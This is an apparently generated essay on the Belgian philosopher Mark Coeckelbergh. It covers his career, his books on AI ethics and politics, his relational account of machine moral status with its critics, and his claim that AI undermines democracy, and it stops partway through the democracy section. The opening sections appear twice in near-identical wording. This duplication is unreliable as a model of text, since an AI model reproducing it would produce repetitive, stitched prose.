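# Mark Coeckelbergh on the moral status of machines, AI and democracy, and existential risk

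## Who is Mark Coeckelbergh, and how do his books on AI fit together?

Mark Coeckelbergh (b. 1975) is a Belgian philosopher of technology who writes mainly about robots and artificial intelligence. He is Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna. He holds that a machine's moral status depends on how people relate to it and speak of it, not only on what goes on inside it. He also argues that AI, as companies now build and own it, undermines democracy. He sees much of the talk about machines ending humanity as a mixture of religion, myth and power.

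An entity has *moral status* if it deserves consideration for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a toaster does not. On this view, beating a neighbour's dog wrongs both the dog and the neighbour, while smashing the neighbour's toaster wrongs only the neighbour. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers the two topics in separate sections, among ten main debates in the field. Coeckelbergh has written on both.

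### Career and advisory work

Coeckelbergh took his doctorate at Birmingham, according to the author's note in Coeckelbergh (2022), *AIの倫理学*, the Japanese edition of his *AI Ethics*. His web profile, *Bio*, lists posts he held before or alongside his Vienna chair: managing director of a Dutch inter-university centre for ethics and technology, professor at De Montfort University in England, and president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology. He also leads a centre for environmental and technology ethics at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague.

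Coeckelbergh sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as the profile mentions and the United Nations' *Panel Members* confirms. The panel has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Coeckelbergh (2026) announced in February 2026 that the General Assembly had appointed him on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates for three-year terms, according to *Belgian philosopher*, an interview with him by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. He told the interviewer that he favours global governance of AI but thinks binding rules are unlikely any time soon. He also said that the panel's role is more to supply scientific expertise than to govern.

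Earlier, in June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The philosophy news site Daily Nous named Coeckelbergh among them in *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The group wrote 33 policy recommendations and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements for AI systems; its mandate ended in July 2020, according to the European Commission.

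When the guidelines appeared, Coeckelbergh (2019) wrote in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines* that he was proud to have contributed. A year later, he and a fellow member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticised the Commission's White Paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background two months after the White Paper. According to Peschl, at the University of Vienna, they argued that the White Paper rightly stressed trustworthiness, but that ethics had almost vanished from it and the Commission had no plan to train people who could work across ethics and engineering.

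### From robots to politics

The book list on Coeckelbergh's website begins with studies of freedom, autonomy and moral imagination, published between 2002 and 2007. Robots appear in his work around 2010. The University of Vienna's *Publications* lists a 2010 paper on empathy and vulnerability between people and artificial companions, and a 2011 paper, "You, Robot", on how language makes a robot into an "other". His book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) criticizes the way philosophers ascribe moral status. He then wrote books on language, money, romanticism and performance, followed by two introductions, *AI Ethics* (2020) and *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022).

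Among the later books, *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024) narrows the political argument to democracy. *Communicative AI* (2025), written with the American philosopher David Gunkel, is about large language models, and *Artificial Religion* (2026) is about myth and power in how people imagine AI. Coeckelbergh has also continued to write about the robot question, and the University of Vienna's list for 2026 includes a new chapter on moral standing, written with Gunkel.

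### Technology is not a neutral tool

Throughout this work, Coeckelbergh holds that technology affects its users' purposes and options. It can change what people want, what they can say to one another, and who has power over whom. He thinks the common view leaves this out by treating a technology as a means that is good or bad depending on how people use it, so that all the moral questions concern the user.

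*The Political Philosophy of AI* opens with the case of Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters. They had relied mainly on software that matched his driving licence photo with an image of a suspected thief. According to Schmidt's *Book review* (2024), they would not tell him for 18 hours why he had been arrested. When Williams pointed out that the picture looked nothing like him, a detective guessed that the computer had got it wrong. Coeckelbergh compares the case to Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns the charge against him.

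Many facial recognition programs at the time made more false matches for black faces, whatever officers did with the results. Schmidt gives unbalanced training data as one possible cause. Coeckelbergh does mention bad police work, but these errors weaken the defence that the technology was neutral and only careless officers were at fault.

The same book's example of the speed camera helps answer the defender's other reply, that fixing the error rates would make the tool neutral again. Drivers slow down for a speed camera whether or not it works. By the same reasoning, an error-free face recognition system would still change how people behave in a street where they know it may be watching, and it would still give the police a power that the people in the street lack. I find no comparable answer in the plain tool view, which allows for accidents and misuse but not for a device that changes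 conduct while nobody is using it.

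## Who is Mark Coeckelbergh, and how do his books on AI fit together?

Mark Coeckelbergh (b. 1975) is a Belgian philosopher of technology who writes mainly about robots and artificial intelligence. He is Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna. He holds that a machine's moral status depends on how people relate to it and speak of it, not only on what goes on inside it. He also argues that AI, as companies now build and own it, undermines democracy, and he sees much of the talk about machines ending humanity as a mixture of religion, myth and power.

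An entity has *moral status* if it has a claim to consideration for its own sake. Most people think that beating a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, but that smashing the neighbour's toaster wrongs only the neighbour. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. Coeckelbergh has written on both topics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* places in separate sections, among ten main debates in the field.

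### Career and advisory work

Coeckelbergh took his doctorate at Birmingham, according to the author's note in *AIの倫理学* (2022), the Japanese edition of his *AI Ethics*. His web profile, *Bio*, lists other posts as managing director of a Dutch centre for ethics and technology, professor at De Montfort University in England, and president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology. He also leads a centre for environmental and technology ethics at the Czech Academy of Sciences.

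Coeckelbergh sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the profile and the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. Coeckelbergh (2026) announced in February that the General Assembly had appointed him on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years, according to *Belgian philosopher*, an interview by the UN information centre UNRIC. In the interview, Coeckelbergh said he favours global governance of AI but thinks binding rules are unlikely soon, and that the panel will concentrate on scientific expertise.

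Earlier, in June 2018, the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, lists Coeckelbergh as a member. According to the Commission, the group wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements for AI systems, and made 33 policy recommendations before its mandate ended in July 2020.

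When the guidelines appeared, Coeckelbergh (2019) wrote in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines* that he was proud to have contributed. A year later, two months after the Commission's White Paper on AI, he and a fellow HLEG member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticised the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. According to a summary by Peschl, at the University of Vienna, they argued that the White Paper rightly stressed trustworthiness but barely mentioned ethics, and that the Commission had no plans for training interdisciplinary experts in AI ethics.

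### From robots to politics

The earliest books listed on Coeckelbergh's website, published between 2002 and 2007, are about freedom, autonomy and moral imagination. He turned to robots around 2010. The University of Vienna's *Publications* page lists a 2010 paper on empathy and vulnerability between people and artificial companions, and a 2011 paper, "You, Robot", on how language constructs "artificial others". His book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) is a critique of how philosophers ascribe moral status. He then wrote books on language, finance, romanticism and performance, followed by two introductions, *AI Ethics* (2020) and *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022).

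Among the later books, *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024) narrows the political argument to democracy. *Communicative AI* (2025), written with the philosopher David Gunkel, is about large language models, and *Artificial Religion* (2026) is about AI, myth and power. Coeckelbergh also still writes about the moral status of robots. For 2026, the University of Vienna lists a new chapter on moral standing, written with Gunkel.

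### Technology is not a neutral tool

Throughout this work, Coeckelbergh holds that technology can affect its users' purposes and options. It can change what people want, how they speak to one another, and who has power over whom. He thinks the common view leaves this out by treating a technology as a means that is good or bad depending on how people use it, so that all the moral questions concern the user.

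*The Political Philosophy of AI* opens with the case of Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters. The police had relied mainly on software that matched his driving licence photo with a picture of a suspected thief. For 18 hours, according to Schmidt's *Book review* (2024), they would not say why they had arrested him. When Williams pointed out that the picture looked nothing like him, a detective guessed that the computer had got it wrong. Coeckelbergh compares the case to Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns the charge against him.

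Coeckelbergh mentions bad police work, which a defender of neutrality could blame. But many face recognition programs at the time also had significant problems with black faces, including more false matches, whatever the officer using them intended. Fixing the error rates would not make the tool neutral either, as another example in the same book suggests. Drivers slow down for a speed camera whether or not it works. By the same reasoning, a flawless face recognition system would still change how people behave in a street where they know it may be running. The view that technology is a neutral tool can account for accidents and misuse, but not for a device that affects behavior even when it is off.

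Coeckelbergh told UNRIC that a person who writes with a language model is no longer an author in any traditional sense, and that it is unclear what they are instead.

None of this means that we can't shape technology. Grácio's (2024) chapter-by-chapter excerpts from *AI Ethics* include a passage on philosophers who think humans have always been technological beings. On their approach, people should argue about ethics while developers are still building a system, not only complain afterwards. A harder problem is Schmidt's objection that it is not easy to tell how far AI causes echo chambers on social media and how far the companies' pursuit of profit does. Coeckelbergh could reply that the business model is part of the technology, since he writes in *AI Ethics* that there is no such thing as AI in itself and that technology is always also social and human. But the more of society one counts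 as technology, the less the thesis adds to the familiar point that society is not neutral, and the harder it becomes to know whether to change the algorithm or the companies' ownership.

### *AI Ethics* (2020)

*AI Ethics* is a short book for general readers. Its first chapter, which appears in Czech as *Zrcadlo, zrcadlo, pověz, kdo je nejchytřejší*, begins with the Go champion Lee Sedol in tears after losing 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in March 2016. Coeckelbergh soon turns from the fear that machines will become our masters to systems already in use, such as COMPAS, which American courts use to predict who will reoffend. He asks who benefits from such systems, and who shapes the future of AI when a few very large companies develop it.

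Santoni de Sio (2021) divides the rest into four parts in *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021*. Chapters 1 to 6 place AI in the history of ideas and explain the technology. Chapters 7 to 9 discuss privacy, responsibility, bias and the future of work. Chapters 10 and 11 cover policy, and chapter 12 covers the climate.

In the early chapters, Coeckelbergh mainly argues that disputes about AI are largely disputes about human beings, over what intelligence and understanding are and whether a mind needs a body. Rojas Cortés (2021) points out in *AI Ethics de Mark Coeckelbergh* that the chapter on moral status separates moral agency, whether a machine can itself act rightly or wrongly, from moral patiency, whether anyone can wrong the machine.

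Coeckelbergh's account of responsibility starts from Aristotle, who held people responsible only if the action originated with them and they knew what they were doing. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. The driver of a partly automated car may have had no real control at the moment of a crash and may not have known that the car could behave as it did. Many engineers, companies and devices were also involved. Coeckelbergh keeps responsibility with humans rather than the machine, and asks developers to build systems so that people can, as far as possible, explain a decision to anyone affected who asks why. He also argues that engineers cannot settle questions of bias without a theory of justice, because someone has to decide whether a fair system ignores group differences or gives an advantage to people who already have less.

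The policy chapters draw on his time as an adviser. He found that ethics documents from different countries were remarkably similar, and that the difficulty begins when people try to put the principles into practice. He argues that developers and governments must also be free to stop a project. Otherwise, he writes in a line that Grácio quotes, responsible innovation "remains a fig leaf for doing business as usual". He also wants a positive ethics that describes the good life with technology, though he grants that societies with many cultures may never agree on one. In the last chapter, he asks why anyone should worry about AI when the climate is the urgent problem. He also warns against AI that serves as an "alienation machine", a way of denying that humans are bodily creatures who depend on the earth.

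Some of what he wrote about AI's abilities is out of date. He described machine learning as mostly pattern recognition, with people playing an important role at every stage, from framing the problem and preparing the data to choosing the algorithm and interpreting the results. The technology "simply doesn't work" without programmers and data scientists, according to a passage in *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, a student's selection. AI agents now write software, prepare data and design experiments for long stretches on their own, though people still build the systems, set the goals and answer for the outcome. Santoni de Sio reports, and shares, the book's view that general AI is nowhere near. That view has held up less well, now that a single model can converse, program and do advanced mathematics.

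Coeckelbergh also wrote that AI lacks understanding, sensitivity and wisdom, and that "wisdom cannot be delegated to machines", because it grows out of bodily experience and dealings with other people. Better performance by AI does not refute this, but it makes the claim depend more on the argument that good judgement needs a body and a life among others. An introduction of this size only outlines that argument.

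### *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022)

Santoni de Sio's main criticism of *AI Ethics* was that Coeckelbergh mentioned the power of the large technology companies late in the book and never explained that it comes from their control over the systems that collect people's data. *The Political Philosophy of AI* answers much of this criticism.

Coeckelbergh thinks ethics is insufficient by itself for several reasons. Ethicists of technology tend to look for harm to individuals, and so miss slow changes in a whole society, such as a loss of trust. They also often rely on political terms. Calling an algorithm discriminatory, for example, assumes some account of equality. And a list of principles leaves open who gets to decide about AI. He adds that political philosophers may in turn have to revise their own concepts, because AI "transforms the conditions under which politics is done", a phrase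 Jordan quotes in his review *The Political Philosophy of AI*. Coeckelbergh even wonders whether thinking about politics and thinking about technology should merge. Schmidt finds this slightly exaggerated but agrees that each field needs more of the other.

**Freedom** comes first. Face recognition and predictive policing threaten negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by other people or the state. Coeckelbergh follows John Stuart Mill in placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict liberty, so police who want to scan a crowd must show a considerable risk of harm or some weightier principle. Software can also threaten freedom as autonomy by steering people's choices without forbidding anything. He then draws on Hegel and Marx to ask whether people who produce data for companies are exploited workers, and whether the wish for robot servants prolongs an old way of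 thinking about slaves. Jordan complains, fairly, that Hegel's account of master and slave gets only one sentence.

The problem for **equality and justice** is bias. COMPAS is the clearest case in Coeckelbergh's books. A disproportionate number of the people it wrongly predicted would reoffend were black. Liberal philosophers can object that the system treats individuals unequally. Theorists of class and identity look instead at the group's history and may demand that a system actively correct for it. A programmer would have to do different things to satisfy each view, which is why Coeckelbergh concludes that no algorithm is politically neutral.

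Under **democracy**, he discusses manipulation, echo chambers and, drawing on Hannah Arendt's work on loneliness and distrust, the danger of a new totalitarianism. Echo chambers do fundamental damage if democracy means citizens reasoning together, but only limited damage if it means counting votes. Schmidt wanted more on the opportunities, such as whether machine translation could give the European Union a common public forum.

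**Power** is the concept that *AI Ethics* most lacked. Coeckelbergh follows Marx in treating AI as an instrument of capitalism, and Michel Foucault in treating it as a means by which people learn to discipline themselves, as drivers do when they see a speed camera. He adds his own idea of "technoperformances", in which AI increasingly choreographs how people move, think and feel. Babushkina (2023), in *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making*, thinks this idea is still only a metaphor. Her more serious objection is that Coeckelbergh, in asking whether the knowledge AI provides is enough for political decisions, assumes that it provides knowledge at all, when its output may be false, meaningless or open to misreading.

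In the chapter on non-humans, Coeckelbergh considers how AI affects animals and the climate, and then whether an AI system could belong to a political community, perhaps as a citizen. Jordan lists the possible grounds for admission: consciousness or sentience, the ability to perform certain tasks, relations of mutual dependence with people, or some intrinsic value. Coeckelbergh had been arguing about the choice between such grounds since his work on robots a decade earlier.

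## Does a machine's moral status depend on what it is or on how people relate to it?

Most philosophers would say that it depends on what the machine is. To find out whether a robot has moral status, they ask whether it is conscious, for example, or whether it can suffer. Coeckelbergh calls this the *properties approach*. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set it out in three steps:

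1. Having a certain property, P, is enough to give something a certain moral status, S.
2. The entity in question, E, has P.
3. So E has S.

Peter Singer's argument for animals takes this form. Any being that can suffer deserves moral consideration, pigs can suffer, and so pigs deserve moral consideration. The inference can only show that something has moral status. To exclude robots, one has to add that nothing without P has that status, which people who call robots "mere machines" usually take for granted.

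Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. He asks how we know that P is the right property. Singer chose the capacity to suffer, while Tom Regan, another defender of animals, chose being the "subject of a life", with desires, memories and expectations. Coeckelbergh writes in *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013) that there is no "Book of Values" where we can look up the answer. He also asks how we know that E has the property, since nobody can observe another creature's consciousness directly. Finally, he thinks the properties approach cannot make sense of how people behave. Owners of Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps elderly people company, know that it is a machine but stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet, and the approach implies that they are confused.

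The two doubts show that nobody can be certain of a robot's moral status, but Coeckelbergh needs to show that this status depends on something other than what the robot is. Someone who doesn't know whether fish feel pain can still think the answer matters to how we should treat fish.

### From social relations to declarations

Coeckelbergh first sketched an alternative in 2010. Robots at the time were neither conscious nor sentient, so under the standard theories they deserved no moral consideration. But he argued that moral consideration comes in degrees, and that a robot might deserve some of it without having rights. He proposed basing it on social relations and on the robot's features as they appear to the people who live with it. A robot that took part in social life might then have what he tentatively called "soft rights".

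Relations could easily become another set of facts to establish about an entity, and we would then need to know which relations count and whether the entity stands in them. Coeckelbergh saw this problem, and in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) and the 2013 paper he turned from the relations between entities to the *conditions of possibility* of ascribing moral status, meaning the language, social relations and technologies that shape how an entity appears before anyone judges it. He borrows Wittgenstein's term "form of life" for the shared habits and practices in which words have their meaning. A person who meets a robot has already learnt to say "it" and "machine", and to sort the world into people and things. No individual can change this at will. Moral status "grows", as in the book's title, when the way a society lives and talks changes.

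The *performative view* of 2023 gives speech a more active role. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people perform some actions by speaking, as when a couple marry by saying their vows. John Searle added that a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept it as money. Coeckelbergh thinks that moral status works in a similar way. Declarations of human rights helped to create those rights as a social reality, and people have to keep affirming them, in words and deeds, for them to mean anything. On this view, saying "Robots are just machines" describes robots and also helps to keep them in that status.

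Coeckelbergh's example is a 2021 dispute in which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson attacked him on Twitter because he and a co-author had written of the robot Sophia's "citizenship" rather than its "honorary citizenship". He argues that it would be hard to see why anyone got so upset if the two sides had only been describing a robot. This is weak evidence, since people also get upset about matters of fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe. But he is right that Bryson wanted to change how people talk about robots.

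### Gunkel and the face of the other

David Gunkel reaches a similar position starting from Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another person's face makes a demand on us, before we know anything about what that person is. Levinas had only human faces in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals and machines, and asks how to respond to a robot before asking what it is.

Coeckelbergh welcomes the extension but thinks that a meeting between "I" and "you" leaves too much out. He thinks that whether a robot can have a face for someone also depends on how the people around them talk about robots, the technologies they live with, and even their religion. He has also emphasized the standing of machines less than Gunkel has. He makes no straightforward claim that people should treat robots as others, and in 2013 he personally doubted that relations with robots would ever make this possible.

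### Is it wrong to kick a robot dog?

Boston Dynamics kicked its robot dog Spot to show that it could regain its balance. Responses included "Poor Spot!" and "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong." Coeckelbergh discusses this case in *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), along with that of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that lost its head and arms to vandals in Philadelphia.

On the properties approach, the main question is whether Spot can suffer. It can't, so the kick did not wrong Spot. There may still be an indirect reason not to kick it. Kant thought that a man who has his old dog shot breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the humane qualities he needs in dealing with people. For robots, Coeckelbergh thinks the best argument of this kind comes from virtue ethics: someone who makes a habit of abusing robots develops a bad character, whether or not he goes on to hurt anyone. This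 argument doesn't require proof that violence against robots leads to violence against people, which is as disputed as the same claim about video games. But it explains the wrong entirely by its effect on the kicker. One could also set a less demanding standard and give moral status to anything sufficiently interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Most people would object that a machine can be all three and still feel nothing.

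The relational approach starts with how Spot appeared to the people watching. They saw something with a dog's name that moved like a dog and staggered when someone kicked it. Names and stories affect how people treat robots. When the robot ethicist Kate Darling asked people to smash small toy robots called hexbugs, they hesitated significantly more if she had introduced the toy with a name or a lifelike backstory. Some viewers saw the engineers' test of a machine as an attack on a dog. For Coeckelbergh, seeing Spot as a machine is one way of relating to it, and not automatically the correct one.

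Coeckelbergh doesn't say whether the kick was wrong. He recommends caution and patience, and suggests that when a machine seems to be in pain we might respond first, "just in case the suffering is real". This is a strange reason for him to give, because if moral status depends on relations and appearances, it shouldn't matter so much whether the suffering is real. The advice makes much better sense if suffering is what matters and we are unsure whether the machine is suffering.

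### Does anything go?

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, argues that feeling responsible for a thing does not give it moral status. If it did, he says, his pencils would have moral status, because he likes them and expects people to treat them with care. A whole society of pencil-worshippers could ask outsiders to respect its customs, but not to conclude that pencils matter morally. Similarly, he adds, nobody would conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so. Kęstutis Mosakas, who defends the properties approach, also objects that moral judgements will become inconsistent without fixed criteria.

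Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that relativism, properly understood, does not mean that anything goes. They prefer to speak of pluralism, in which cultures share norms but interpret and apply them differently. Once a community has established a moral status, it is a social fact that does not depend on any individual's wishes. Only some claims about status will make sense within a given language.

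This answers the case of Müller's own pencils, since one man's fondness doesn't create a social fact, but it doesn't answer the case of the red-haired women. Contempt for them is a social fact in their society, and the more stable it is, the worse for them. Coeckelbergh accepted in 2023 that his view may involve cultural relativism, though not individual relativism. He also wrote that if he claimed today that some humans have no moral status, people would most likely ignore him, because the claim does not, "or no longer", make sense. But it once made sense to a great many people, who were wrong, and a theory of moral status should allow us to say so.

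If everyone despises a being, Coeckelbergh can at least show how the contempt came about. In "Facing Animals" (2014), he and Gunkel argued that language, technology and the absence of social relations turn animals from a "who" into a "what". Industrial farming, for example, defines pigs as raw material. People may hold on to a category less firmly once they learn that it has a history. But a belief's history does not show that the belief is false, and respect for pigs would have a history too.

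Gunkel's version looks more promising here because, on Levinas's account, the other has a claim on me before I decide anything. If that claim holds even when everyone refuses to acknowledge it, it protects the despised, but then it no longer depends on how people actually relate to them. If the claim instead depends on how people decide to respond, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also write, the despised lose that protection. A being that everyone ignores is even worse off, since nobody ever meets it face to face.

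On the properties approach, both beings can at least appeal to something that does not depend on other people's opinions. A slave could say "I can suffer and reason as you do", and be right whatever the slaveholders thought. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that Western culture argued this way for the emancipation of slaves and women. In the 2025 chapter, he and Gunkel emphasise that people have also used rationality and consciousness as excuses for abuse. This is true, but the abusers often denied that their victims had properties they plainly had. That is more a reason to test for properties honestly, and perhaps to choose a better one than rationality, than a reason to give up on properties.

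### Explaining moral status or justifying it

Much of this depends on whether Coeckelbergh is explaining how people ascribe moral status or telling them how they should. In 2023, he distinguished a weak and a strong version of the performative view. On the weak version, declarations explain how moral status becomes a social fact, but whether a being really deserves it is a separate question. On the strong version, moral status consists only of the social facts that speech and other acts create.

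The weak version is plausible, and someone who believes in the properties approach could accept most of it. The strong version competes with the properties approach, and it abandons the red-haired women. Coeckelbergh thinks it is hard to stop at the weak version. He says that even "all humans really have those rights" is an attempt to get people to act, so the performance extends into morality. But a sentence can be an attempt to get people to act and also be true or false, like "The bridge is out" when it is said to make a driver stop.

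*Is moral status done with words?* (2024) also presents a dilemma for the explanation that successful declarations establish moral status. It argues that individual declarations are likely to fail because they don't follow the established conventions of moral discourse, and that the appeal to declarations is both unnecessary and implausible. Marriage does seem different. A registrar has the authority to marry a couple, but nobody has similar authority over moral status, and someone who says "fish matter" normally offers reasons for thinking that they already do.

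### Do properties come back in disguise?

People cuddle the robot Paro because it looks like a baby seal and responds to them. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, concludes that the relational approach is a camouflaged properties approach, since the properties of others determine how we relate to them. Abootaleb Safdari makes a similar complaint about Coeckelbergh's version, which he calls "superficial" and at risk of slipping back into the properties approach it was meant to replace.

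Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never wanted to do without properties, and that properties matter as they appear to us within a relationship. They also turn the objection around, arguing that the properties approach is itself disguised relationalism, because people first decide who matters and then "find" the property that justifies the decision.

Sætra also objects to relying on appearances because people see minds in all sorts of things, such as a child's security blanket or the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*. Someone must then decide which of these attachments count. Excluding the volleyball because it has no mind would make moral status depend on real properties again, and letting society decide would bring back the problem of those whom society despises.

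The reply also doesn't answer Sven Nyholm's objection, which is more careful than Sætra's. Nyholm grants that we usually don't identify someone's properties first and then work out how to treat them, but he denies that this makes mental properties unimportant to how we should treat them. Similarly, a judge may reach a verdict by instinct and look for the legal grounds afterwards, but the law still determines whether the verdict was right.

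In "Not Relational Enough?" (2024), Anna Puzio makes the opposite criticism and calls for an "eco-relational" approach to robot ethics. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh list her among the critics worried about relativism, borrow her title to describe Safdari's complaint, and credit her with developing relational environmental ethics, but they don't answer her separately. They could reply that Coeckelbergh's conditions of possibility already reach well beyond one person and one robot. That would not answer a related objection from Sætra. He argues that in care ethics a genuine relationship goes both ways, whereas in their approach only the human's side counts and what goes on in the robot is irrelevant. He therefore thinks the approach is still centred on human beings, although its defenders present it as a way out of human-centred ethics. It is hard to see how they could avoid this while making moral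 status depend on human language and culture.

### An experiment with AI art

Whether relating to a machine changes the status people give it is partly an empirical question. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, ran an early test with 448 participants. Forty-five of them helped to select ten AI-generated pictures that people found hard to tell from human work. In the first study, 140 others valued the pictures at up to $10,000 each and rated the mind of the AI system that had made them. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants who saw the pictures before rating the system gave it an average of 0.42 for its capacity to feel, while those who saw them afterwards gave it 0.25. The difference was not statistically significant.

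In the second study, 263 participants also saw the values other people had given the pictures. The researchers tripled these values for one group and divided them by three for another. They then asked, among other things, whether the system deserved protection and could have rights. The average rating for moral status was 1.17 and did not differ significantly between the groups.

In the first study, people who had to think about the system's mind before seeing the pictures valued them at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 in the other group. Beliefs about what the machine is seem to have affected how people related to its work, which is the opposite direction to the relational approach. The effect did not appear in the second study. Lima and colleagues suggest that relations and properties may be intertwined.

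I don't think the null result counts against Coeckelbergh. Putting a price on ten pictures hardly amounts to a relationship, and the researchers say the task may not have simulated the social interactions he and Gunkel have in mind. Months of living with a companion robot would be a fairer test, though it would show only how people come to ascribe moral status, not whether they are right to do so.

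### What if a machine might be sentient?

The philosopher Jeff Sebo responds to uncertainty in nearly the opposite way. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he bases the case for AI welfare on the chance that AI systems are sentient. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report he co-wrote, recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, estimate the probability that particular systems are moral patients (beings that others can wrong), and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. The report treats a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some systems will be moral patients in the near future as sufficient reason for these steps.

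Sebo turns Coeckelbergh's second doubt, about whether E has the property, into a probability to estimate. The first doubt remains, because Sebo has to assume that sentience matters, though few people seriously doubt that suffering does. For Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, an AI's moral status is a socially constructed recognition that emerges from its relationships. Sebo can say that a possibly sentient program running in a data centre may already matter, even if nobody talks to it or knows about it. On the relational approach, it is hard to see what would give that program any status. The relational approach can, however, give status to a much-loved Paro that feels nothing, which is hard to justify on Sebo's approach.

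Caution can also be a reason not to grant AI moral status. According to *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, a 2026 paper, giving AI too much moral status is the more likely danger in the short term. So-called AI psychosis is one sign of this danger, and one-sided relationships with AI may draw care away from beings that clearly need it. This is an argument against Sebo, but it is also a problem for the relational approach, because the usual reason for calling such a relationship misplaced is that the AI has no mind, which is a claim about what the machine is.

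Coeckelbergh seems to share the concern about where care goes. He co-wrote "Why Care Practices Should Prioritize Living Beings Over AI" (2025). Its title seems to conflict with his earlier work, since he wrote in 2010 that relational views don't fix a hierarchy of entities in advance. Putting living beings ahead of AI looks very much like such a hierarchy, and being alive looks like a property. He could reply that the priority concerns how to share limited care, not moral status. He could also appeal to vulnerability. Dorsch, in a later paper on AI welfare that draws on a "Precarity Guideline", suggests that suffering matters morally in large part because the being that suffers is vulnerable. In 2013, Coeckelbergh raised the possibility that machines can never be true companions because they aren't vulnerable in the way we are. If vulnerability matters because people can only have a mutual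 relationship with something that also needs care, the priority fits the relational approach. If it matters because a vulnerable being can be harmed, whether or not anyone relates to it, Coeckelbergh would be basing moral status on a property too.

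## How does he think AI undermines democracy, and what would he do about it?

Coeckelbergh's political work, like his work on robots, starts from relations. In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024), he argues that the way companies and governments now build and use AI damages the principles of liberal democracy, such as freedom and equality, and the ties between citizens that make self-government possible. How serious the damage is depends on what democracy is.

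On a *thin* conception of democracy, such as the economist Joseph Schumpeter's, citizens should choose between competing elites at elections and leave the governing to the winners. Coeckelbergh defends *thick democracy*, in which citizens also take part in public debate, listen to people who disagree with them, and sometimes change their minds. He takes much of this from Jürgen Habermas, who held that citizens should settle common questions by giving one another reasons. Republican philosophers from Aristotle to Philip Pettit add that citizens should deliberate about the common good. Ahn, in *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants “Democratic AI” to Build a Common World*, quotes a description of democracy as "the participation in, and co-creation, of a common world".

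This is why echo chambers on social media worry Coeckelbergh more than they would worry Schumpeter. Elections still take place, but "public opinion becomes a collection of private opinions". Much of Coeckelbergh's diagnosis depends on the thick conception of democracy, so someone who sides with Schumpeter can worry about lies told to voters without sharing most of his other concerns.

In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025), Coeckelbergh presents thick democracy as a middle way between Plato, who wanted those with knowledge to rule without the people, and the thin view, on which the people need not know anything. This is a reason to want thick democracy, but it doesn't show that any country has had it. Coeckelbergh grants that there was no "Garden of Eden" before language models, so his claim must be that AI moves societies further from the ideal. That claim is partly empirical, and Pieper,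 in *Book Review- Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to do About It*, complains that Coeckelbergh's book lacks the detailed case studies and data that would help to support it.

### From the technology to the harm

Coeckelbergh argues that AI threatens freedom by helping campaigns manipulate voters. A company collects data on what people read and buy, and a campaign uses it to guess what frightens each voter and send a message to match. His example is Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used social media data to target voters for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Language models make this easier because they can write a different message for every voter. Voters still mark their ballots alone, but Coeckelbergh asks what the freedom to vote means if someone has manipulated the beliefs behind the vote. Governments can also use such data to watch and censor their critics, which he calls "digital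 authoritarianism".

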